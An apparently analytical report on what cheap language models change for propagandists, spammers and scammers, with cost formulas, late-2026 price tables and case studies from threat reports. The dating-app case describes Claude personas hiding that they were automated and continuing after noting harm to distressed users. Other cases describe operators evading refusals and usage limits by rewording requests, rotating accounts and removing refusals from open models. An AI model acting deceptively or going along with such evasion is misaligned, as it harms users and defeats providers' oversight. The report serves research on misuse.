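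Models passed the 25% threshold some time ago. Musser cites an experiment in which GPT-3, a model from 2020, wrote 18 propaganda articles, and 16 of them (89%) argued for the intended claim. That is a low standard, and writing an article is a different task from writing a tweet, but the result is far above the threshold.

At p = 0.75, a campaign of 10 million posts saves $3 million on average compared with writing every post by hand, with a 95% interval of $430,000 to $9.4 million. The cost per post falls by more than 67%. The interval reflects only the width of the assumed ranges, so if real wages or speeds lie outside those ranges, the real saving might lie outside the interval.

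Ten million posts is a lot for a government's covert accounts. Musser estimated how many tweets various governments' covert accounts had posted, using the size of the files that Twitter released for October 2018 to December 2021. Only Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey exceeded 10 million, and Russia had about 5 million. These are probably undercounts, since the releases had long gaps and covered only one platform.

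Musser then varied one input at a time, holding the others at the middle of their ranges. The break-even point depended almost entirely on α, and the size of the saving depended mostly on wages and writing speed. No result depended heavily on inference cost, the only input a cheaper model changes directly.

In the formula, the saving per post depends much more on how fast the writers work than on the inference cost. With p at 0.75 and everything else at its midpoint, slowing the writers from 25 posts an hour to 5 raises the saving from 16 cents to 84. Raising the inference cost fortyfold, from the bottom of its range to the top, lowers the saving only from 28 cents to 25.

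### What a tenfold cheaper model adds

For example, at the midpoints the wage is $5.47, a propagandist writes 15 posts an hour by hand, α = 6, the inference cost is 1 cent and p = 0.75.

- A hand-written post costs 5.47/15 = $0.365.
- A reviewer checks 90 drafts an hour, or one every 40 seconds, so each draft costs 5.47/90 = $0.061 in wages. Adding a cent for inference and dividing by 0.75 gives $0.094 per usable post.
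- With a model that is ten times cheaper to run, inference falls to a tenth of a cent and the usable post costs $0.082.

Having people review AI-written posts instead of writing posts themselves saves 27 cents a post, and using the cheaper model saves another 1.2 cents. For Russia's 5 million tweets, spread over more than three years, adopting AI would have saved about $1.35 million and the cheaper model another $60,000.

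The extra saving also disappears if the cheaper model is a little worse, because the reviewer has to read the bad drafts too. If p drops to 0.65, a usable post costs $0.095, slightly more than before. One more bad draft in every ten therefore cancels a tenfold cut in running costs. If p fell below about 0.64, even a model that cost nothing to run would make each usable post more expensive than before.

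Hackenburg and colleagues' single-message experiment suggests that small models may not lose that much on short posts, though it measured persuasiveness, not p. A propagandist using a distilled model that stays on topic as often as its teacher would still save the 1.2 cents.

The price of the model matters more when reviewers spend less time on each draft. It matters much more when their wages are also low, a combination that falls within Musser's ranges but that varying one input at a time can't reveal. If staff earn $1.41 an hour, write 25 posts an hour by hand and check drafts ten times as fast, they spend about 14 seconds on each draft. Checking then costs about half a cent per draft, less than the one cent for inference, and a model that costs a tenth as much lowers the cost of a usable post from 2.1 cents to 0.9. This case is plausible because the wages and pace are roughly those of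 Cyber Front Z.

### Without a reviewer

If nobody checks the drafts, there are no wages to pay, and inference is the only cost of a post. The tenfold cut in inference cost then reduces the total cost tenfold, so 10 million posts cost $10,000 instead of $100,000, or the same $100,000 buys 100 million posts.

Quality also affects cost less when no one reviews the posts. An operator without a reviewer pays IC/p for each usable post, so p could fall from 0.75 to 0.075 before a model ten times cheaper stopped saving money. With a reviewer, p could fall only to 0.65. Without a reviewer, however, the bad posts appear under the campaign's own accounts, where they may embarrass the campaign or expose it, and the formula leaves out that risk.

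In 2023, Musser thought most campaigns would keep a reviewer because they cared about the consistency and quality of their posts. The exception was a campaign that only wants to distract people, where the quality of any one post hardly matters. Musser cites an estimate by Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million social media comments a year, largely for distraction. At a cent each, that many unreviewed comments would cost about $4.5 million a year, and a model at a tenth of the price would save about $4 million of that.

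Some propaganda campaigns got their text for free long before language models. A large share of the posts linked to Egypt and Saudi Arabia in Twitter's data were automated quotations from the Quran. A language model could make such posts more varied but could hardly make them cheaper.

An operator can also check only a sample of the drafts. In the midpoint example, reading one draft in ten cuts wages from 6.1 cents per draft to 0.6. Inference, at 1 cent, is then the larger expense, and a model that is ten times cheaper cuts the combined cost by more than half. Cheap inference therefore helps most when a campaign posts in huge volume, checks little and can tolerate bad posts. It does little for a campaign that depends on a few carefully kept personas, since someone has to read their posts.

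### The same sums at late-2026 prices

Inference has become much cheaper since Musser's paper, especially from small models. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, lists the prices developers charged between June and October 2026. The table applies some of these prices to a 40-token post that replies to a message, with 300 input tokens for the instructions and that message. The last column keeps Musser's midpoints for wages and speeds, and p at 0.75.

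| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Inference cost per draft | Cost per usable post with a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 | $0.005 | $0.0877 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $0.002 | $0.0837 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.001 | $0.0824 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.00005 | $0.0811 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.14 / $0.28 | $0.00005 | $0.0811 |

Luna, the cheapest model here, costs a hundredth as much to run as Fable, the most expensive, but when a reviewer checks the posts, it saves only two-thirds of a cent per usable post, or about 8%. If 75% of Fable's posts are usable and only 69% of Luna's are, the saving disappears.

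A tenfold price cut has already happened. In June 2026 OpenAI charged $1 for a million input tokens and $6 for a million output tokens on the small model it then called GPT-5.6 Luna. By late September its successor cost a tenth as much for input and a twelfth as much for output. The lower prices would have saved a campaign of 10 million reviewed posts about $6,500 out of a bill of more than $800,000.

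Without a reviewer, the same 10 million posts would cost $50,000 from Fable and $500 from Luna, though $50,000 is not much for a government. Even an operator who reads only one in a hundred of Luna's drafts spends about 12 times as much on reading as on inference.

Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, in the last two rows of the table, cost almost the same, though Luna is hosted and DeepSeek V4 Flash is open-weight. Price alone gives a propagandist little reason to switch to an open-weight model, or to distil his own, when a small hosted one is this cheap. If he spent $600 on a private model that then cost nothing to run and wrote equally good posts, he would have to generate about 9 million usable posts before the savings on Luna covered the $600.

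These figures leave out reasoning, the text that many models generate before they answer, which developers generally bill as output. Five hundred tokens of reasoning would add 2.5 cents to a post from Fable and 0.025 cents to one from Luna. Short propaganda posts hardly need it, and an operator can often reduce it or turn it off.

### Agents and the missing reviewer

How much this matters now depends on how many campaigns still have someone review posts before publishing them. At least a few operators had stopped reading their posts by the spring of 2023. Musser mentions networks of Twitter accounts that posted ChatGPT's stock refusal messages, which a reviewer would have deleted.

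Since then, developers have built agents, programs in which a language model operates software over many steps by itself. *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes campaigns from Iran, China and two Israeli companies in which hundreds of agents opened fake accounts and posted from them. According to unnamed US officials, the agents handled every stage with minimal human interaction. The officials and security researchers also called the campaigns crude. So propagandists can now leave out the reviewer, though the quality seems to suffer.

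It is harder to say how common this is. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) sorts AI-enabled campaigns into four levels and distinguishes people who use AI to manage many accounts from true swarms. At the third level, agents change their messages and targets in response to engagement, with less human supervision. The paper concludes that nobody has yet shown fully autonomous swarms to be in wide use.

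OpenAI's investigations still find people working on propaganda operations. In OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), operators asked ChatGPT for social media posts and for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms. They also used it to extract usernames, format data for worksheets and polish their work reports, which suggests that they reported to managers. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (2026), published four months later, describes internal reporting in both a Russian and an Iranian operation, and mass posting of comments in the Iranian one. However, OpenAI cannot see agents that run on open-weight models, so its reports probably overstate how much human labour remains.

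Besides rejecting bad drafts, a reviewer can make the propaganda more persuasive. *How Persuasive Is AI-generated Propaganda?* describes a survey experiment in which editing the prompt for GPT-3, selecting among its outputs, or both made its propaganda more persuasive, and in some conditions as persuasive as the original propaganda. GPT-3 is now very old, and an editor has less to improve when a model writes well at the first attempt, so dropping the reviewer probably reduces persuasiveness less than it did with GPT-3.

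Agents also make inference expensive again because they reread their earlier work at every step, and so use far more tokens than a single draft does. Woolf reports that in coding, this rereading accounts for 96 to 99% of token spending, even though model developers charge less for text the model has already processed.

Suppose an agent takes 20 steps to find a conversation, write a reply and post it, and re-reads 10,000 tokens at each step. That makes 200,000 tokens per post. At the reduced rates, those tokens cost 5 cents with Fable 5.1, 0.2 cents with GPT-6 Luna and less than 0.06 cents with DeepSeek V4 Flash. Ten million posts would cost $500,000, $20,000 and $5,600 respectively, excluding any charge for new text. The number of steps is a guess, but the ratios between the models don't depend on it.

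A cheap model saves a propagandist the most when an agent replaces the human reviewer. An agent running on Fable costs more than half as much per post as a human reviewer with the same model, while one running on Luna costs about a fortieth as much. The agent also does work that Musser's formula leaves out, such as opening accounts and deciding where to post, so it saves more in wages than the formula implies.

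A small model that writes perfectly good posts may still fail at running the accounts, because completing 20 steps in a row is harder than writing one short post. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from mistakes, it finishes all 20 steps in only 36% of its attempts. At 99%, it finishes 82%. The persuasion experiments with small models did not test this kind of reliability.

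### What the formulas leave out

Musser's formulas cover only the cost of the text. A campaign also needs accounts and ways to reach an audience, which Musser says may cost more than the writing. The Internet Research Agency's estimated budget for 2014 was $10 million, half of it for cash payments, probably salaries. If all of that half had paid for writing, having staff review a model's output instead of writing would have cut the whole budget by about 37% at the midpoint figures. A tenfold cheaper model would then have saved another 1.6% of the original budget. Both numbers are upper limits, because some of the staff must have done other work.

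A propagandist who uses a cheaper model still has other costs. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that people who misuse the company's models typically combine them with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. *IO Factory* (2026), a simulation of AI-enabled campaigns, treats the whole life of a campaign as the unit to measure, partly because agents can maintain stable identities for long periods. The cost per post is a poor measure of what such a campaign costs.

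Leaving out quality also makes language models look less useful than they are. Human propagandists often copy and paste the same text across accounts, or write stilted English that gives them away. A language model can avoid both problems at no extra cost, and can produce things that a small staff would struggle to write. Jessica Brandt's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) describes a Russia-linked operation that used ChatGPT to build a plausible research institute, with papers and the names of real experts who had never agreed to appear. The operation's posts reached few people. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), DiResta accepts that generative AI can improve both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but considers it an open question whether these campaigns change public opinion.

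The formulas also assume that propagandists want to save money, and some may not care much. Musser suggests that propagandists respond more to tools becoming easy to use than to tools becoming better, because deepfake videos remained a minor part of Russian campaigns for years after the technology existed. The accounts that posted ChatGPT's refusals show that some operators chose that easy-to-use tool, even though Musser estimates that an adapted open model would have been cheaper for all but small campaigns.

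Whether a propagandist has reason to cut costs depends on who does the work. A private firm that sells influence by contract keeps whatever it saves on staff, and governments gave such firms at least $60 million in public contracts between January 2019 and November 2020. In a ministry that spreads the work among thousands of officials, no one gains from cutting the cost, and a department whose status depends on its headcount may prefer to keep its writers. Since propagandists can rarely tell whether a campaign has changed anyone's mind, their managers have little basis for demanding better value. Such offices may pass up even the 27 cents a post they would save by using reviewers instead of writers, and a smaller model would save only about a cent more.

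## How do the economics differ for spam and scams?

A spammer sells or steals something, so unlike a propagandist he can count what his messages earn. His profit on one message is

profit = r × V − S − T − q × H

Here r is the share of messages that end in a payment, V is the revenue from one payment, S is the cost of sending a message and T is the cost of writing it. For frauds that also need a conversation, q is the share of messages that draw a reply and H is the cost of handling each reply. A language model can lower T and H, and better text might raise r. It does little to lower S, which covers the machines and addresses used to send the messages.

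### Twenty-eight sales from 350 million emails

In spring 2008 a team of computer scientists measured r directly. They infiltrated Storm, a network of infected computers that sent spam on its owners' orders. The team controlled machines that relayed some of those orders, and changed the links so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised site. The copy showed an error at checkout, so the results count attempts to buy.

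Over 26 days, these machines relayed instructions to send 347.6 million emails advertising an online pharmacy. Mail servers accepted about 24% of them. The emails led to 10,522 visits to the site, and 28 visitors tried to buy something, or one for every 12.4 million emails. Those purchases would have brought in $2,731.88, or $7.86 per million emails.

Spammers who rented a network like Storm reportedly paid a little under $80 per million emails. The pharmacy's sales scheme probably kept half the revenue, leaving the spammer only about $4 per million emails. The team therefore suspected that Storm's owners were sending the pharmacy spam for their own profit, in which case their main cost was the wages of two or three good programmers. The researchers saw only about 1.5% of the network. If the whole network had advertised the pharmacy at the same rate all year, sales would have been about $3.5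 million.

People responded more often when the email asked for less. Storm also sent fake electronic postcards that tricked people into installing its software. These worked about once in 265,000 emails, about 47 times as often as the pharmacy spam. The team warned against applying its rates to other campaigns, and the figures are now 18 years old. They still help in judging how small a cost has to be before a bulk spammer can ignore it.

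### What it costs to write every email afresh

Storm's text cost almost nothing because one template served for millions of emails. A language model can't make that cheaper, but it can vary the wording, which leaves less repeated text for filters to match. The table uses late-2026 prices and assumes that each email takes 100 tokens of instructions and 100 tokens of text, and that the spammer keeps $3.93 per million emails and owns the network that sends them.

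| How the spammer writes the text | Cost of text per million emails | Sales needed to cover it, compared with Storm's |
|---|---|---|
| One template | almost nothing | the same |
| 10,000 versions from GPT-6 Luna, each sent 100 times | $0.60 | 1.15 times |
| New text for every email, from a model at a tenth of Luna's price | $6 | 2.5 times |
| New text for every email, from GPT-6 Luna | $60 | 16 times |
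| New text for every email, from Claude Fable 5.1 | $6,000 | about 1,500 times |

The price of the model matters far more to spammers than to propagandists. A propagandist who still pays someone to check the drafts saves about a cent a post by switching to a model ten times cheaper. Nobody checks bulk spam, and each email earns a few millionths of a dollar, so even GPT-6 Luna is too expensive to use for every email unless sales rise sixteenfold.

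Running a small model at home doesn't solve the problem either. A laptop that writes 50 tokens a second would take 23 days and about $11 of electricity to write a million of these emails one at a time. The part of Storm that the researchers watched sent 18 million on an average active day. A spammer could use faster hardware and write many emails at once, but he would probably do better to write a few thousand versions and reuse them.

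Whether new wording could raise sales enough depends on why so little spam reached inboxes. The team's test account at Gmail received about one in 14,600 of the pharmacy emails in its inbox. If sales rise in proportion to deliveries, a sixteenfold increase would require about one in 900 to get through. New wording might help, but only against filters that judge the text. Many mail servers also refused messages from known spamming addresses, regardless of wording, and 81% of the infected computers that reported back to Storm appeared on one widely used blacklist, most of them before the team saw them receive any instructions. Filters and sender checks have changed a great deal since 2008, so the gain today could be larger or smaller.

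### Why a scammer might want fewer replies

Bulk spam needs no conversation, so a message that nobody answers costs the spammer almost nothing. In an advance-fee fraud, by contrast, the scammer promises a share of a fortune, often from Nigeria, and then spends days or weeks persuading anyone who replies to pay invented fees. Most people who reply will never pay, but he has to write to them too.

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, worked out when this is worthwhile. Let d be the share of people who would pay in the end, G the net gain from each of them and C the loss on each of the others. Pursuing everyone makes money if d × G is greater than (1 − d) × C, which rearranges to

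d > C / (G + C)

If one person in a hundred would pay, the gain from that person has to be more than 99 times the cost of a failed attempt. For spam, a failed attempt costs almost nothing, so it can be profitable even if very few people would pay. A failed advance-fee fraud costs more because the scammer spends time on people who reply, which is why the story is absurd. A far-fetched email puts off sceptics before they take up the scammer's time, so a larger share of those who reply are gullible enough to pay. Popular Science's *Those Nigerian Scam Emails Spin an Outrageous Yarn for a Reason* (2012) quotes Herley's view that a more plausible email would attract more replies, including more from people who would pay, but would make less money overall.

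### What happens when conversation becomes cheap

A language model that handles the replies lowers C. Suppose a victim is worth $2,000 and a failed conversation takes a hired worker four hours at $5 an hour. C is then $20, and the scammer needs about one victim in every 100 people who reply. If a model instead writes 100 messages of 50 tokens each, and reads an average of 3,000 tokens of instructions and earlier messages before each one, the conversation costs $3.25 with Fable 5.1 and about 3 cents with Luna. The scammer then breaks even at one victim in about 600 replies with Fable and one in about 60,000 with Luna. He no longer needs to deter sceptics, so he can send a believable email and answer everyone who replies.

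The cheapest model isn't always the most profitable for a scammer. Suppose 10,000 people reply, and 100 of them would pay a scammer using Fable. Using Luna instead saves about $32,000, the value of 16 victims, so Luna is the better choice if it loses fewer than 16 of the 100. If 500 of the 10,000 would pay, the saving is still worth only about 16 victims, so Luna has to keep 97% of them to be the better choice. A cheap model therefore suits a scammer sorting through unlikely prospects, while one who has already found promising victims has more reason to pay for the model that is best at conversation.

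Herley also considers an attacker who chooses his targets in advance. He gives each person a score, based on where they live or work for example, and pursues everyone above a cut-off. In one of Herley's examples, the score ranks a person who would pay above a person who wouldn't 90% of the time. A lower cut-off brings in more of both, and the attacker should keep lowering it until

(extra share of payers reached) / (extra share of non-payers reached) = ((1 − d) / d) × (C / G)

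When the right-hand side equals 100, the scammer's best cut-off reaches 5.18% of the payers and 0.029% of everyone else. When it equals 1, he reaches 81.8% of the payers and 18.2% of everyone else. The right-hand side is proportional to C, so making each attempt a hundred times cheaper lowers it from 100 to 1. He then finds about 16 times as many victims and pursues about 630 times as many people who will never pay. Herley assumed the shape of the scores and did not measure it, so real scammers will differ, but the formula still implies that cheaper attempts lead to more victims and a much larger increase in wasted approaches.

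Those wasted approaches are a large part of the harm. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Society therefore lost about $100 for every dollar they earned, even without counting costs in other countries. This ratio is an average, and an extra million emails that a filter deletes unseen may do little damage. But it means that cheap text could make spam considerably worse for everyone else without making spammers rich.

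### Emails written for one person

Spear phishing is an attempt to trick a particular person with a message that draws on details of their life or work. Before language models, someone had to research the target and write the email, so criminals had reason to save spear phishing for valuable targets. Business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a boss or supplier and asks for a payment, can justify that effort. Puri cites an FBI figure of $2.9 billion lost to this fraud in 2023.

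According to Puri, a 2024 trial by Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 wrote spear-phishing emails as persuasive as those of human experts. Puri adds that several open-weight models with fewer than 32 billion parameters have since overtaken Claude 3.5 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' replies and vote for the better one. That suggests a good gaming graphics card can now run a model that writes such emails about as well, though Chatbot Arena votes don't measure how well a model deceives people.

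Researching a target costs little with any model. If an agent reads 50,000 tokens about a target and writes a 300-token email, the bill is about 52 cents with Fable 5.1 and half a cent with Luna. A criminal who hopes for a five-figure transfer can ignore the difference, but one who wants $50 from each of a million people would pay $515,000 with Fable 5.1 and $5,150 with Luna. Cheap models matter most for scams that fall between bulk spam and elaborate fraud, where personalizing a message used to cost more than it brought in.

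Fraud also has costs that no model removes. Herley points out that thieves can steal millions of passwords, but to empty the accounts they must recruit and manage "mules", people who move the stolen money. If a gang is short of mules, more convincing emails will only get it more passwords that it can't use.

### Growth figures from security companies

Puri also repeats a widely quoted statistic from SlashNext, which sells phishing protection, that phishing incidents rose by 1,265% between October 2022 and September 2023, as generative AI spread. This is weak evidence about AI, because the number of incidents a company reports depends on how many customers it has, what its software can detect and what it counts as an incident, all of which can change in a year. The figure also doesn't show who or what wrote the messages, and SlashNext benefits commercially from alarm about phishing.

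Surveys can also mislead by counting people who only know a victim. Puri cites the antivirus company McAfee, which reported that 25% of the American adults it surveyed had experienced an AI voice scam or knew someone who had. If each respondent would have heard about such a scam from any of 50 friends and relatives, only about 0.6% of people would need to have experienced one to produce that result. The 25% figure could therefore be accurate even if these scams are fairly rare.

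A better approach is to run an AI-text detector over a large collection of spam and correct the result for the detector's errors. If a detector catches 80% of AI-written emails, wrongly flags 5% of human ones, and flags 10% of the collection, the true AI-written share is (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or about 7%. Researchers can estimate the false alarm rate from emails sent before late 2022, when hardly any spammers used language models. The rate at which the detector misses AI text is harder to estimate because it varies with the model and the prompt.

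Researchers can't tell whether AI has made spam worse from the AI-written share alone, even if they measure it perfectly. A spammer who uses a model to polish an old template raises that share without sending more emails or finding more victims. Researchers would also need to know how much spam reaches people and how much money those people lose.

### A dating-app fraud with two kinds of model

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a fraud that depended on long conversations. A China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 personas run by Claude talked to at least 25,000 people and produced about 2.36 million messages. Writing that many messages without AI would have taken about 350 people, each sending one a minute for eight hours a day.

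Users in the United States swiped through profiles. About three in four were Claude personas and the rest were real people, but users had no way to tell them apart. Matching and messaging used up an allowance, and users bought more with in-app coins. The studio told Claude never to admit to being automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to take each conversation through a fixed series of stages. Other software faked likes and visitors, played recorded video when no real person was free, and tracked users who had begun to suspect a bot.

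The real people were gig workers, whom the studio paid for each message, video call and social media follow. Their main role was to make the apps look authentic by doing what Claude couldn't, such as appearing live on camera. A small model from another company suggested three replies for each match. When the worker tapped one to send it, Claude no longer answered automatically. The small model also rated the attractiveness of faces and moderated photos and voice recordings, while a third model edited the profile pictures.

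Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. The instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no single conversation revealed the deception or the charges. In a few cases, including some where users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning but continued. The studio bought access through Chinese resellers, switched between accounts, and hid parts of the apps from Apple's and Google's reviewers. Anthropic banned the accounts and passed details to the other AI companies and both app stores.

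The studio already had a small model that it could have tried for everything, but it gave the unsupervised conversations to Claude. Anthropic doesn't give the studio's reasons or its costs, but a rough estimate shows why price may not have decided the choice. With 2,000 input tokens and 40 output tokens per message, 2.36 million messages would cost about $21,000 at the late-2026 price of Claude Opus 5.5, or at most 83 cents a user. The same messages from GPT-6 Luna would cost about $520. Opus would be worth the extra money if its conversations persuaded the average user to spend another 81 cents on coins.

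The small model's task was easier because a person chose among its suggestions. If half of a model's replies are usable and each one is independent of the others, at least one of three will be usable 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³), and the worker can ignore the bad ones. Claude's replies went straight to the user, who might have stopped paying after a clumsy one.

This single case comes from a company that can see only the frauds that use its own models. It suggests that a fraudster will pay for a strong model when long conversations earn the money, and use a small one for short, supervised tasks. This may change because small models keep improving.

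## Which models do known campaigns use?

The clearest public case of propagandists writing with a small model is CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) concludes that the network probably writes articles on its own servers with an "uncensored" copy of Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. An uncensored model has been altered so that it rarely refuses requests. The campaigns that OpenAI and Anthropic exposed in 2026 mostly used ChatGPT or Claude, but those companies can see only their own users.

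### How investigators traced CopyCop's model

Recorded Future, a company that sells intelligence about online threats, counted about 300 websites that CopyCop set up between January and September 2025. At least 141 of them posed as French media outlets, and 94 targeted the German election. John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs the sites with support from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. They take articles from real news outlets and rewrite them with a language model. Recorded Future counted sites, not articles, so its figures don't show how much text the model produces.

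Nobody outside the network has seen the model running, so the investigators had to infer which model it was, partly from the network's articles. One article from February 2025 still contained the model's reply to its instructions. The reply mentioned formatting the text as JSON, a format that other software can read, and gave January 2023 as the model's knowledge cutoff.

At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan complained that Western models were biased, mentioned an uncensored version of Llama, and said he had asked the Russian state news agency TASS for articles to train models on. He later told French journalists that he didn't rely on commercial services. Their footage showed a script that restarts Ollama, a program for running models on your own computer. Recorded Future also found a login page for a similar program at a web address linked to Dougan. The Washington Post and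 the US Treasury had already reported that the GRU helped pay for his servers.

These clues make it very likely that CopyCop is itself running some version of Llama. The evidence for which version is weaker. Recorded Future looked for a Llama model with about the right knowledge cutoff, then picked the two most popular uncensored versions, Dolphin and Lexi. The summary of its report says CopyCop is likely using both, while the body says only that it is potentially using one of them. Popularity is weak evidence of what one man installed, and the cutoff dates that models give for themselves are often wrong. Still, the date fits the small model better than the large one. Meta gives March 2023 as the cutoff for Llama 3 8B and December 2023 for the 70-billion-parameter version.

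Dougan complained about what Western models would write, and no evidence suggests that he switched to save money. The switch also lowered the quality of the output. Recorded Future thinks that removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, which would explain why CopyCop's operators struggled to get clean JSON and kept publishing the model's notes to them. For example, one "exclusive" about a coming Russian attack ended with a note that the rewrite aimed to be clear and concise.

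### Was the model distilled?

According to its documentation, Meta trained Llama 3 8B on more than 15 trillion tokens of public text, then on public instruction datasets and over 10 million human-annotated examples. Meta doesn't mention using a larger model to train it. CopyCop is therefore evidence about small open-weight models, but only weak evidence about distillation.

If CopyCop uses Dolphin, it benefits from black-box distillation, because Dolphin's developers trained it partly on replies written by OpenAI's models. However, Llama 3 8B could already follow instructions when Meta released it. Quantization may have helped more, because Ollama usually downloads models in a compressed form, often at 4 bits per parameter. But Dougan could probably have run the model uncompressed on the servers the GRU paid for.

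CopyCop could have had almost the same model even if researchers had never developed distillation, because it needed Meta to publish the weights and someone to remove the refusals.

### One site before and after it adopted AI

CopyCop used commercial models before it hosted its own. Wack, Ehrett, Linvill and Warren (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied DCWeekly, an older site in the same network that began using an OpenAI model in September 2023. They compared articles from before and after that date, and tested how readers responded to each kind in a survey experiment.

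After the change, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers found the newer articles about as persuasive as the older ones. This is better evidence of what AI does for a working propaganda outlet than a laboratory test would be, because the operators chose the tool, prompts and topics themselves.

The study covers one site and has no comparison group. The news changed in the autumn of 2023, and the site's staff or budget may have changed too, so AI may not account for the whole increase. The study also measured the move from no AI to a hosted model. Nobody has published a similar comparison for the later move to Llama, which would show what a propagandist gains or loses by switching to a small private model.

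### China's "cyber special operations"

In February 2026 OpenAI described a campaign that went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help with it. In mid-October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan an operation against Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. She had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The plan included negative comments about her, complaints to politicians from people posing as foreign residents, and accusations that she had far-right sympathies.

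ChatGPT refused to help a user plan the campaign. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, with five of the original six themes. OpenAI then found memes and a hashtag from the report on X, Pixiv and Blogspot, none of which appeared to come from its models. The refusal may have denied the operators some planning help, but they ran the campaign anyway.

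The user's other reports described a much larger effort that he called "cyber special operations". One claimed that 300 people in a single province were working on it, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. They harassed dissidents, filed false complaints to get accounts suspended and forged documents. According to the reports, they also used AI for monitoring, translation and writing, mainly open-weight models on their own machines. Teams in the user's province had tried two Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI could not confirm this.

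Even if the claim is true, the models may not have been small. OpenAI doesn't mention their sizes in its description of the user's reports. The full DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs a rack of expensive chips, but its developer also released six distilled versions with 1.5 to 70 billion. Qwen2.5 comes in sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion. A police department that can employ hundreds of people can presumably also afford a large model, and its main reason for running one locally may be to keep its work away from foreign companies.

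Local AI had not replaced the staff or brought much of an audience. In one report, the user wrote that his unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of them (under 0.3%) had received more than 300 shares or comments. The campaign's YouTube videos about Takaichi had at most four views each by late November.

### Campaigns that stay on hosted models

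Other Chinese operators still preferred ChatGPT. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups that used ChatGPT to write comments and draw cartoons for fake accounts on X. One group, probably the social media team of a private company that works for provincial governments, blamed AI data centres for rising American electricity bills. The other criticised American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI blocks access from China, so both groups had to disguise their location with VPNs. OpenAI says it cannot tell why they chose an American model when capable Chinese ones were free to download.

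A Bangladeshi operation that Anthropic exposed in September 2026 closely resembles the scenario that machine learning researchers warn about. One man in a rural district wrote a program that used Claude to produce batches of 15 headlines, three invented news stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. Other software turned the results into videos and queued them for YouTube months ahead. The stories supported the Awami League, a party out of power since 2024, and the operator wanted them simple enough for villagers to understand. He produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories.

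That is so little text that a laptop writing 50 tokens a second could produce all 100 batches in under two hours, assuming 3,000 tokens per batch. Instead, the operator kept using a hosted model, rotating through 29 Claude accounts to get around usage limits and avoid detection. Anthropic doesn't give his reasons. Small models tend to write worse Bengali than English, so quality may have mattered, or he may have just used what he knew.

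Anthropic also found an operation much like CopyCop. LKM Company, a French advertising agency, used Claude to write and rewrite at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for about 70 fake news sites. In every prompt, the agency asked for JSON in a fixed structure, the kind of output CopyCop's operators struggled to get. If each article took 1,500 tokens of input and 800 of output, the whole set would cost about $200 at the late-2026 price of Claude Opus 5.5 or about $5 with GPT-6 Luna, and a laptop could generate it in 40 hours. The 70 web addresses would cost more, $700 a year at $10 each, so the agency had little to gain from a cheaper model.

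Some campaigns have used models mainly for tasks other than writing propaganda. A Turkish company used Claude to build and run a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia. The platform used census and electoral data to target voters in all 222 constituencies, and managed about a thousand fake accounts on X. When Claude refused some requests, the operator reworded them and continued. Claude also rewrote articles for the platform's fake news site, but much of its work was programming, which requires a more capable model than writing a short post does.

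The Russian operation in OpenAI's October 2026 report used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to the operators' superiors, and AI-generated fakes were a minority of the work, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently did not know who employed them. Much of what the centre published was the staff's own research, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

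The operators used ChatGPT to help make some of the fakes, including forged leaks and scripts for audio recordings. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes one clip in which a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied it. In Peru, the operators claimed to have posed as an education authority and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Polish news site reported on one event, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on Bandera's supporters.

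Evidence in that case pointed to Politology, a successor to the Wagner Group's influence business. Anthropic linked the same organisation to a man in the Central African Republic who used Claude to write scripts for a radio station, draft employment contracts requiring loyalty to Russia, and score the staff's articles. If both attributions are right, the same Russian organisation was using models from two American companies on two continents. CopyCop had shown a year earlier that a Russian network could operate without those companies' models.

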